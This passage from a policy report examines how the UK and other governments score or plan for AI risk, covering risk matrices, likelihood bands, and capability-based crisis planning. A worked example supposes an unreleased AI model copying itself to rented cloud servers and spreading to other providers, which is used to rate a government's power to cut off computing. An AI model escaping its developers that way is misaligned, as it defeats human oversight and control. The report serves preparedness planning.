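A scientist who worked on the report should approve the final release, including the headline and the ministers' quotations. The Cardiff press offices were free to refuse suggestions and often did, so approval should be compulsory for statements about the evidence. Ministers would still decide what policy to announce and how strongly to argue for it. The same rule should cover any later speech or letter that cites the report. If there is no time for a full check, speechwriters can use a page of sentences the scientists prepared in advance.

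Every release and speech about a projection should also contain one sentence of uncertainty. In a release, it belongs in the first three paragraphs and, if possible, in a quotation too, because reporters often reuse quotations whole. For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, it could have read:

> By 2030, AI progress could slow, continue at today's pace or accelerate dramatically, and experts do not agree on which is most likely.

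Caveats should be hard to cut from a quotation. When quoting Sunak, two newspapers removed "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" by starting the quotation a few words later. If he had said "there is even a very small risk that humanity could lose control", an editor would have had to cut into the middle of the phrase to remove the caveat. Speechwriters should also expect the most alarming words in a speech to become the headline, and put the caveat beside them.

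An announcement that gives a number should also state what was measured, the success rate and the period, and the method should be public on the same day. Promised benefits should be checked in the same way as risks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary in 2023, said there was "no question that AI can and will transform the world for the better", which is a stronger forecast than anything the discussion paper says about the pace of progress.

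After publication, the press office should compare the first news stories with the report and ask for corrections where they change its meaning. A request to replace "on same scale as" with "a priority alongside" would have been easy to justify.

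## Scoring AI risk in the UK National Risk Register

AI has been in the UK's National Risk Register since 2023, but the government has never published a score for it. Planners can look up the chance of a severe pandemic in the next five years (5–25%), but not the chance of a disaster caused by AI.

### How officials score a risk

Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which begins by describing a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, for example, half the population falls ill. The likelihood and impact scores apply to that scenario, not to the hazard in general, so a department that describes a milder event will usually give it a higher likelihood and a lower impact.

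Departments tend to base scenarios on past events. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, criticised this in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023). It objected that the pandemic scenario still used figures from a 2011 influenza plan, including a 2.5% fatality rate, although government modellers had warned in 2018 that a higher rate could not be ruled out. A department writing a scenario for an AI disaster would have no precedent to start from.

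The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, which can change quickly, or within five years for accidents and natural hazards. Departments use data, models and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards. For malicious risks, they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the vulnerability of the targets, and combine the three into a percentage.

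The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) contains the scoring bands, which the government kept in the 2025 edition. The last two columns give examples of what each impact score means.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Term from the probability yardstick | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Remote chance | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Remote chance | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
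| 3 | 1–5% | Remote chance | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Highly unlikely | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Unlikely to almost certain | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because the government regards every risk in the assessment as relatively unlikely. An event with a 30% chance therefore gets the same score as one with a 95% chance.

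Officials score impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They then combine the seven scores into one. Specialists from industry, charities, universities and government review the results, partly to identify areas of uncertainty. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) adds that each expert panel has an independent chair.

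Officials plot the risks on a grid of five columns for likelihood and five rows for impact. They combine some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plot each group at the average of its members' scores, which can hide a very severe scenario. As The Record pointed out, the 2023 register grouped all cyber attacks together, including attacks on the electricity network, which if successful could cut off every customer without a backup generator. The group scored 3 for impact, or "moderate".

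How officials divide a subject into entries also affects its apparent rank. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* noted that cyber attacks on infrastructure had a higher impact score in 2023 than small chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. But the register splits chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into three entries by size. The medium-sized attacks were in the same cell of the risk matrix as cyber attacks, and the largest scored 5 for impact.

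### How the register shows uncertainty

Likelihood and impact scores each have a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The pages about individual risks show uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted dot. The government's explanation of the method does not give the probability these lines cover, so readers cannot tell whether the true value has, for example, an 80% or a 95% chance of falling within them. The main matrix shows each risk only as a number in a cell, without uncertainty lines.

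The lines can be very long. In the 2026 edition, the government added a risk called "digital resilience failure", based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that its likelihood could be from 1% to over 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the 25 cells, across three columns and three rows. The main matrix puts the risk in one of them, at 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact.

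The labels for the scores also cause confusion. The register describes a 5–25% chance as "highly unlikely", while the government's guide to the 2026 edition calls the same band "High". Local planners use similar labels, as in Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), where 5–25% is "High" and anything above 25% is "Very High". BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for business continuity managers, then told readers that a pandemic had "a high likelihood of occurring". A 5–25% chance is high compared with the other risks on the list, but most readers would expect "a high likelihood" to mean more than 50%.

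Ministers can also overstate how probable the register's risks are. In an October 2025 answer about climate tipping points, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), security minister Dan Jarvis described acute risks as events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". On the probability yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%, but most of the risks in the register have a probability of 25% or less.

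### AI in each edition

Tech Monitor reported that AI first appeared in the register in 2023. In that edition, the government stopped assessing chronic risks alongside acute ones, so AI appeared in a section on risks that the register no longer covered.

| Publication | What it contains about AI | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register, August 2023 | A short description, as one of several examples of chronic risks | None |
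| National Risk Register, January 2025 | Two sentences and a line in a table of chronic risks | None |
| *Chronic Risks Analysis*, July 2025 | A four-page chapter | None |
| Guide to the National Risk Register, July 2026 | AI as an example of a chronic risk, and as an influence on acute ones | None |

In the 2023 edition, the government wrote that AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks and that there was "uncertainty about its transformative impact". It gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples, and mentioned the forthcoming safety summit at Bletchley Park. The 2025 edition kept the examples but dropped the longer description and the remark about uncertainty. By then an analysis of chronic risks existed, but it was classified, so the public could see only the list of headings.

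Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the July 2026 edition, including attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. The government's guide also describes new entries for interference in democracy and disruption to the criminal justice system. None of the additions it describes is itself an AI risk, although AI could contribute to several. The register now has 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios.

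The more important change in 2026 is that, whenever officials update the assessment, the owner of each acute risk must now show how chronic risks such as AI affect it. The government says AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and lowering the barrier to entry. AI can therefore raise the score of another risk, but the matrix does not show how much of that score comes from AI. The likelihood bands are also wide enough to hide a large effect. If AI raised the chance of a particular attack from 6% to 20%, its likelihood score would remain 4.

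### The effect of calling AI a chronic risk

Acute risks are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life. The UK government says the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual assessment of probability and impact less effective.

This is sensible for many of AI's effects. Job losses and declining trust in the media have no starting date, so officials have no event to assign a probability to. And emergency planners have to restore a hospital's computers after a cyber attack whether or not the attackers used AI.

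But some possible AI disasters would be sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks. Under the UK's own definitions, the sudden kind would be acute and the gradual kind chronic. Because the government puts both under a single chronic heading, neither gets a likelihood score, although its objection to probabilities applies only to the gradual kind.

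The government can also score a risk that has no past cases. It scores attacks that have never happened in the UK by combining judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability. Officials could adapt this to a sudden loss of control by asking how often AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, what such a system could do, and how well people could stop it. The result would be very uncertain, but the government already publishes a score for digital resilience failure with an uncertainty range covering nine cells.

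A published score also lets outsiders question the assessment. In January 2025, the government raised the likelihood score for disruption to global oil trade routes from 2 to 3, or from 0.2–1% to 1–5%. By July 2026, the Cabinet Office was reporting the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. One event cannot prove that 1–5% was too low, and the closure may not match the register's scenario exactly. But anyone can compare the score with the event and ask the risk owner for an explanation, which they cannot do for AI.

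### The Chronic Risks Analysis

In July 2025, the UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks. GO-Science and the Cabinet Office developed the method. They reviewed the literature, explored possible futures through workshops and existing government scenarios, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They describe the result as a snapshot that is "not about predicting the future", and plan a new edition before the end of the current parliament.

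The chapter on AI focuses on frontier systems and covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyber attacks and the effect of automation on jobs. A diagram links AI to two acute risks in the register because people may use it to design biological weapons or organise more sophisticated cyber attacks. The chapter does not mention loss of control.

Its section on the future describes two short-term trajectories and two longer-term uncertainties, without dates. Almost every statement uses "could" or "may". For example, an AI arms race "may ensue", and easier access to AI "could empower less sophisticated malicious actors". The government did not use the probability yardstick available to it here, so readers cannot tell which of these developments it considers more likely.

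The chapter's most precise claim about the pace of AI, that the computing resources used to train AI models double every 3–4 months, is also its least reliable. The chapter prints the claim in large type, and the text says the doubling is "currently" happening, but the source is a government review from 2023. Doubling every 3–4 months means growing 8 to 16 times a year, whereas Bengio and colleagues report fivefold annual growth, which is a doubling time of about five months.

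| Growth in training compute | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months | 16-fold | About 1,050,000-fold |
| Doubling every 4 months | 8-fold | About 33,000-fold |
| Bengio and colleagues | 5-fold | About 3,100-fold |

A planner who extended the government's rate to 2030 would overestimate the growth by a factor of 10 to 340. The chapter does not specify which models the rate describes or when it was measured. Either detail would have helped readers notice the problem.

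The Cabinet Office's progress report of July 2026 summarises the longer-term challenges from AI in one paragraph. It calls the risks "large" and "overlapping" but gives no probability or level of confidence. A page earlier, the same report expresses "high confidence" that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, will develop later in the year. Decades of observations support that forecast, so the government could not have given AI the same rating, but it could have used "low confidence".

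### Loss of control and the department's own register

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review and that the 2025 edition referred to AI "as a chronic risk". He said that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, "covers the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" and "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

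Jarvis did not give a yes or no answer to the question about the next edition. His answer shows that officials have been able to write loss-of-control scenarios, but not whether they have estimated how likely those scenarios are.

The department set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to keep the register. In early 2024, an MP asked how many risks it contained. The department gave no number, but said it had promised to publish the register and that publication would "commence from Spring 2024" (Parallel Parliament, 2024).

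After that summer's general election, the new government said in September 2024 that the register helped it reduce the risks' "impact and likelihood", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This suggests that officials consider likelihood in some form. When a peer asked about the register in December, science minister Patrick Vallance no longer promised to publish it. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, he said only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public".

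Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Burnham's new government has since decided to disband the department and that a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was being set up. Anyone who wants to know about the register will first need to find out which team now keeps it.

A detailed scenario for an AI-assisted attack could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold parts of such a document. But the government handles this problem in the National Risk Register by grouping sensitive risks and removing details. The UK Health Security Agency has also published a specialist assessment, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025), which uses techniques developed for the classified national assessment. A similar edition of the AI register could leave out how an attack would work and still give the scenario's likelihood band.

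So far, the public statements about loss of control describe how bad it could be but do not give its likelihood. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer quoted AISI's warning that, in the worst case, unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The House of Lords Library briefed peers that both the likelihood and the impact were uncertain. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the AI minister, told an MP in March 2026 that many experts took the possibility seriously.

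### A worked example with a rising probability

If the government decided to score an AI risk, officials could not infer its likelihood from a capability trend alone. Capability is only one of three factors in the register's method for attacks, and defenders may be reducing their vulnerability at the same time. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles in 4.7 months, the chance of a successful attack does not necessarily double.

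But officials might still conclude that the chance was rising fast. The numbers in this example are invented. An AI-enabled event has a 1% chance of happening in the first year, and the yearly chance doubles to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The chance of at least one event in n years is

P = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

where p<sub>1</sub> is the chance in the first year, p<sub>2</sub> the chance in the second year if the event has not yet happened, and so on. Over two years, P is 3.0%, which scores 3. Over five years, it is 28%, which scores 5.

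The score therefore depends on whether officials call the event malicious. If criminals used AI to cause it, officials would assess its likelihood over two years and put it in the middle column of the matrix. If an AI system caused it by accident, they would assess its likelihood over five years and put it in the rightmost column. Readers would conclude that the accident was much more likely, although the yearly probabilities are identical.

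The growth rate matters just as much, as the next table shows. Every row starts from a 1% chance in the first year.

| Yearly growth in the chance | Chance in year five | Two-year total and score | Five-year total and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.0%, score 3 | 4.9%, score 3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.1% | 2.5%, score 3 | 12.6%, score 4 |
| 2 times | 16% | 3.0%, score 3 | 28.0%, score 5 |
| 3 times | 81% | 4.0%, score 3 | 87.9%, score 5 |

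With a two-year period, the score is 3 whatever the growth rate, so readers cannot tell from it that the risk is rising. With a five-year period, the score can be 3, 4 or 5 depending on the growth rate, so officials would have to choose a growth rate before they could assign a score. Even then, a 28% chance and an 88% chance would both fall in the top band.

A score can also go out of date quickly. In the row with yearly doubling, an assessment made one year later would start from 2% and give a two-year total of 5.9%, which scores 4. The government published the last three editions at intervals of 17 and 18 months. It can now reassess individual risks between editions, but until the next edition, only people with access to the classified assessment would see the new score.

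A single cell on the risk matrix can misrepresent a divided panel. If half the experts expect the yearly chance to stay the same (4.9% over five years) and half expect it to double every year (28%), their estimates score 3 and 5. The average of 16.5% scores 4, which none of them would have chosen. Lines extending from 3 to 5 would show that the estimate is uncertain, but not that the experts disagree about growth.

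### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Some of these problems affect every risk matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described them in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Cox found that relying on a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the most harmful risks tend to be the rarest.

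Five invented risks, scored on the register's bands for likelihood and deaths, show how this happens. Expected deaths equal the chance of the event multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| B | 4.5% | 950 | 3 | 4 | 43 |
| C | 24% | 950 | 4 | 4 | 228 |
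| D | 10% | 1,500 | 4 | 5 | 150 |
| E | 0.1% | 10 million | 1 | 5 | 10,000 |

Because the categories are coarse, A and C share a cell, although C has about 20 times as many expected deaths. The ranking of A and B is also reversed. A ranks higher because it has the same impact score and a higher likelihood score, but B has almost four times as many expected deaths.

The UK's matrix limits these errors better than many others. The bands for likelihood and deaths both rise about fivefold with each step, so adding a risk's two scores gives a rough guide to its expected deaths. In the middle of the grid, two risks can be ranked in the wrong order only if their totals are one point apart, such as A with 8 and B with 7.

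This protection fails at the ends of the scales, because a likelihood score of 1 has no lower limit and an impact score of 5 has no upper limit. D has a total score of 9 and E has 6, but E has 67 times as many expected deaths. An AI catastrophe that officials considered extremely unlikely would go in the same corner of the matrix as E, next to accidents that might kill a few thousand people. Moving AI onto the matrix would therefore make the government's view of the likelihood public, but it would not show how much worse the most extreme outcomes could be.

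### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of risk matrices usually reply that the matrices are meant to support planning conversations, not to calculate how much money each risk deserves. A fire chief, a water company and a council can use the same grid to discuss what they would do without understanding a probability model.

The government's emergency planning supports this defence. The government chooses a representative range of risks rather than trying to list them all, and prepares for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. If the same emergency hospital beds would help in a pandemic and after an explosion, the relative ranking of the two risks matters little.

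The defence is weaker when officials present the matrix as a ranking. The government's 2026 guide says its approach allows people to "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", but Cox's examples contradict this claim. Staffordshire's planners sort local risks into four groups, from "low" to "critical", and people could easily treat the groups as an order of priority.

If the matrix is valuable because it starts conversations between planners, leaving AI off it makes conversations about AI less likely, however hard the risk is to score. A fire service or water company working through the register will discuss cyber attacks and digital failures, and may discuss how AI could contribute to them, but nothing on the matrix will prompt it to discuss an emergency that begins with an AI system acting in ways nobody intended.

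### What reviewers asked for and how the government replied

The government revised its method before the 2023 edition, informed by a review that included external challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering and by a special House of Lords inquiry into risk assessment and planning. It extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, added a measure of its own ability to deliver services, and moved chronic risks to a separate process. It also published far more of the classified assessment. CLTR counted 89 risks in the 2023 register, up from 38 in 2020.

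The longer period makes a rising risk easier to see, as the worked example shows. But the same reforms removed chronic risks, including AI, from the assessment, so the longer period did not apply to AI. The government said it removed them to make the register more useful to people who respond to emergencies.

CLTR welcomed the 2023 register but made ten recommendations. It pointed out that the register left AI out of its acute risks, even though the government accepted that AI had acute effects, and gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples. The requirement for risk owners to consider AI, described in the 2026 guide, partly meets this criticism. It covers how AI makes existing emergencies worse, but not a new kind of emergency that has no owner.

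CLTR's other proposals have had mixed results:

- *Assess vulnerability as well as likelihood.* CLTR wanted the register to cover existing protections, response plans and how quickly a risk could develop. The government already considers the vulnerability of targets when it scores attacks, but the result disappears into a single percentage.
- *Explore how risks combine.* In March 2026, Jarvis said that policymakers were encouraged to identify linked and compound risks during every update, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2026).
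- *Look 15 to 25 years ahead at chronic risks, including extreme ones.* The *Chronic Risks Analysis* suggests that organisations run their own workshops on the next 20 years and beyond. Its chapter on AI gives no dates and leaves out the most extreme risk.

The think tank returned to the subject in September 2025 with a report on how well the UK was prepared for AI security incidents. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker summarises the report's warning that the risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, was growing as AI became more powerful and more widely used.

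The Covid-19 pandemic also led the government to consider a wider range of scenarios. It had planned for a pandemic resembling influenza. It now promises "multiple and varied scenarios" when it assesses the impacts of a risk, and its pandemic planning covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. An AI entry could benefit from the same approach, with one scenario for an attack that uses AI and another for a system that escapes its operators' control.

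Each scenario would need an owner and a short explanation of its score. To avoid the problems in the worked example, the owner should give the likelihood over both two and five years and state how fast they assume the yearly chance will grow. If the experts disagree about that growth, the entry should give a separate score for each view. This would add a few lines of text to the risk's own page, where the government already prints its uncertainty lines.

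## Other national risk assessments and planning without a likelihood score

Other governments deal with the difficulty of scoring AI risk in different ways. An assessment for the US government describes the risk without estimating its likelihood, a Canadian one averages survey scores, and Dutch analysts treat AI mainly as an influence on other threats.

| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2024 | Netherlands, 2022, updated 2024 |
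|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | 30 years, plus the direction of change over the next ten | Respondents chose from one year to more than ten | "The coming years" |
| Place of AI | A separate risk that mostly amplifies others | A separate entry, and a cause of others | No theme of its own |
| Source of likelihood | Published research, with no estimate for AI | Survey of about 500 people, scale of 1 to 5 | Expert sessions, five-point scale |
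| Measure of impact | Deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and reduced human capability | Scale of 1 to 5 | Five-point scale, applied to six national interests |
| Uncertainty shown | Quality of evidence, in words | None, only averages | No ranges or confidence ratings in the summary |
| AI trend extrapolated | No | No | Not in the chapter on infectious diseases, where AI is a factor |

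### The United States: a risk with no probability

In 2022, Congress ordered an assessment of risks that could cause a global catastrophe or human extinction within 30 years. In response, a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

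They give two reasons for not making probabilities their main result. Evidence is sparse for many of these risks, and even structured interviews with experts would probably not produce reliable estimates for very new ones. The six risks also arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

The summary gives numbers for some of the other risks. The largest volcanic eruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, which is a 0.2% chance in 30 years. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%. For AI, the summary describes the likelihood only as "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, probabilities or values. But the chapter on AI cites three surveys in which the median researcher gave a 2% or 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run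 outcome. Since the summary includes such a wide range for nuclear war, it could have included these figures too, labelled as opinion.

The assessment is also inconsistent about the direction of the risk. A table of changes over the next decade marks AI as "increasing", but the accompanying text says that the uncertainties about AI make it difficult to determine the change with any confidence. An "uncertain" label was available, but the table uses it for none of the six risks. Similarly, an overview table says AI risks "will continue to grow", while the chapter says they "might increase", so officials who read only the tables will miss the uncertainty.

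Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over from humans within 30 years. Readers could easily mistake this for a low probability, although the report warns elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate does not mean the event is unlikely.

The team plotted the risks by geographic extent and quality of evidence instead of using a likelihood-impact matrix. This helps agencies choose a strategy for each risk. They can plan for small asteroids with existing methods because the effects are regional and well understood, but risks with poor evidence and global effects need research and new institutions. For AI, the team marked planning for response and recovery as "not applicable" because nobody knows how a catastrophe would unfold.

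### Canada: one average from 500 people

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), from the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, carries a disclaimer that it is not a forecast. About 500 officials, stakeholders and foresight experts scored 35 possible disruptions for likelihood and impact, and estimated when each could occur. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth on the combined score, tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. The average respondent expected it in six years, around 2030.

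The scale has no percentages, so readers can't tell what probability a score of 4 represents. An average also doesn't show disagreement, since half the respondents could have said two years and the other half ten. The event is vaguely defined as a future in which AI spreads too fast for society to adapt and most people have little idea where it is in use. Two officials could disagree about whether that had already happened.

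Policy Horizons Canada also asked which disruptions would make others more likely, and concluded that six of them, including the one about AI, were even more probable because they were so closely linked. That follows only if respondents had ignored the links when they scored each disruption. Suppose two disruptions each have a 30% chance. The chance of both is 9% if they are independent and 30% if they always occur together, but the chance of each one is 30% either way.

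The report's authors thought that people underrate disruptions that are hard to imagine, so they listed eight that they believed deserved more attention than the survey suggested. They helpfully kept this list separate, so readers can tell the survey results from the authors' judgement. The centre's next report on the subject, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025), opens by stating that AI's advance is accelerating and that uncertainty about its effects is growing, without a figure for either.

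### The Netherlands: AI inside other threats

The Dutch government commissions its assessment from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organisations that includes both intelligence services. Experts scored more than 60 scenarios in nine themes, from infectious diseases to cyber threats, for the network's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The likelihood scale runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and the impact scale from "limited" to "catastrophic". The summary presents the most likely threats, the most harmful and those that score high on both, and the government chooses which to prioritise.

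The update, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), treats AI as one of several technologies that could change existing threats, not as one of the nine themes. The chapter on infectious diseases says that AI might speed up the analysis of dangerous microbes but might also make information about them easier for malicious people to obtain. It adds that these people would still need money, equipment and materials. The analysts conclude that AI could reduce or increase the threat, but they do not estimate the size of either effect.

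The same volume is much more precise about the weather. It reports that hurricanes of the strongest category now reach some Dutch Caribbean islands about once in 39 years and could do so once in 20 to 34 years by 2050. The analysts could give that range because the Dutch weather institute had calculated it, but they had no comparable source for AI's effect on disease.

A separate Dutch analysis, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024), examines AI's effects on territorial, physical, economic and ecological security separately. This suits ministries, which can each turn to their own subject. But as in the UK, an emergency that begins with an AI system has no obvious place in a list of other threats.

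### Capability-based planning

Planners can also set likelihood aside and work out what a government would have to be able to do in many different emergencies. Defence and homeland security planners have used this method, capability-based planning, for decades. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapted it to AI in four steps:

1. *Build a library of scenarios.* The team chose four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. For each class they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. If several fitted, they took the more severe.
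2. *List the capabilities.* Each is an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". The full list has 65.
3. *Rate every capability in every scenario.* Raters decide whether it is applicable, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. *Apply a decision rule.* A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects.

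Nobody estimates the probability of a scenario at any step.

In one of the paper's examples, an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented cloud servers. The ratings below for the capability to cut off computing power are invented, but they follow the team's procedure.

The rater divides the scenario into four moments. The model escapes, the developer notices and tells the government, the model starts running on the rented servers, and a day later it spreads to other providers. The government needs to cut off the servers as soon as the model escapes, but it doesn't learn of the escape until the developer reports it, and it can't act until it knows which servers to target, so the capability becomes usable at the third moment. Acting then would stop the crisis, so effectiveness scores 3. Other customers would lose service for a while, so side effects score 2. No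 other measure would work, so the capability is necessary. But a government without the legal power to order a shutdown could not acquire that power in a day, so it has to prepare in advance.

| Decision rule | Requirement | Does this scenario count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
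| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | No |
| No substitute | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, threat to human survival | Only if the escaped model could cause extinction |

The rater repeats this for the other capabilities and scenarios. A finished matrix shows how often each capability counts under each rule.

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities in that matrix, with at most two raters each, and they describe the results as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed AI system counted in nine (32%). Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation.

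### What planners gain

The method covers emergencies that are left out of a matrix because nobody can agree on their likelihood. It also produces a list of tasks, whereas a department cannot work out what to do from a score of 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact. If most decision rules do give similar rankings, a government can start before its experts agree about timelines. Two of the team's proposals cost little: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking whether officials have working contacts with AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators.

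The worked case also weakens RAND's reason for ruling out response planning. Officials can ask who would detect an escape, who would take charge and which legal powers they would need without knowing how likely an escape is. Some of the RAND team seem to have moved towards supporting such planning. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper that argues for planning a response to loss of control, co-written by Benjamin Boudreaux and Nidhi Kalra, who both worked on the 2024 assessment.

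However, the choice of scenarios can bias the result as much as a bad forecast can. The US government once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorism. Choosing scenarios by fixed features makes this bias easier to see but does not remove it. Seven of the AI scenarios threaten human survival, so with equal weights they make up a quarter of the library, regardless of their probability. The team also admits that its scenarios fit the UK government's "Take-Off" future better than "Slow Burn".

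*Baseline and trajectory of AI*, from Clingendael, a Dutch institute that belongs to the national security network, argues that nobody knows how much room AI has left to improve, and that this makes prediction impossible and scenario planning very hard. This is a problem even for capability-based planning, because planners who don't need predictions still have to imagine scenarios.

### Where probabilities come back

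Officials who have ranked capabilities still need a rough probability to decide which to fund, as they do when weighing a single expensive measure. For example, suppose a government can afford only one of two capabilities, which cost the same. Containing an AI system would prevent £100 billion of losses if people lost control of it, and repairing networks faster would prevent £2 billion of losses after a major cyber attack. Containment is the better purchase if loss of control is more than one-fiftieth as likely as the attack. If the attack has a 20% chance, loss of control must have a chance above 0.4%. Experts who put that chance at 1% and 10% would both choose containment, but one who put it at 0.1% would choose faster repairs.

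Ranking capabilities one by one can also mislead planners. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a government that bought only the top three would still fail. Even if it had all 12 and each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is only 28%. Planners should therefore estimate the cost of complete sets of capabilities for a few scenarios, as well as count how often each capability is useful.

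Expert time is another limit. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios means 1,820 combinations and up to 9,100 judgements for each complete set of ratings. The team tried using language models as raters, but says someone would first have to check their ratings against those of human experts.

### Deciding when to act

Mengesha and colleagues say governments should revisit the plan at signposts agreed in advance, but they do not specify any. Their method can help a government decide what it should have, but not when to invest in it. They also warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action. A planner who wants to use an AI trend as a trigger therefore has to settle several details beforehand.

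The trigger has to allow for preparation time. If a government needs a capability by the time AI reaches a horizon of H, and preparation takes L months, work must start when the horizon reaches

H<sub>start</sub> = H × 2<sup>−L/d</sup>

where d is the doubling time in months. Suppose that shutdown powers take 18 months to put in place and the government wants them before the 80% horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. The last column starts from METR's measurement of about 70 minutes in February 2026.

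| Doubling time | Horizon at which work must start | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 59 hours | October 2031 |
| 7 months | 28 hours | October 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 5.2 hours | October 2026 |

At the fastest pace, which METR measured for 50% horizons on newer tasks, the starting date has already passed. At the seven-month pace, the government has almost two years left. Planners who use a trigger therefore still have to forecast, because they must choose a doubling time to set it. A sensible compromise is to use the fastest plausible pace for cheap steps, such as drafting a law, and a slower one for expensive steps, such as building a monitoring centre.

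Measurement error can also make it unclear whether a trigger has been crossed. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. If the trigger were 300 minutes at 50% success, the central estimate would have crossed it but the lower end would not. At a seven-month doubling time, the lower end would take about six months to reach the current central estimate. Planners should decide in advance which figure to use, based on whether a false alarm or a late start would be worse.

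The test may also stop working before the trigger is reached. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours on its older tasks were unreliable, so nobody could have used those tasks to check a 28-hour trigger. A usable trigger needs a named test, a rule for replacing it and someone with the authority to decide:

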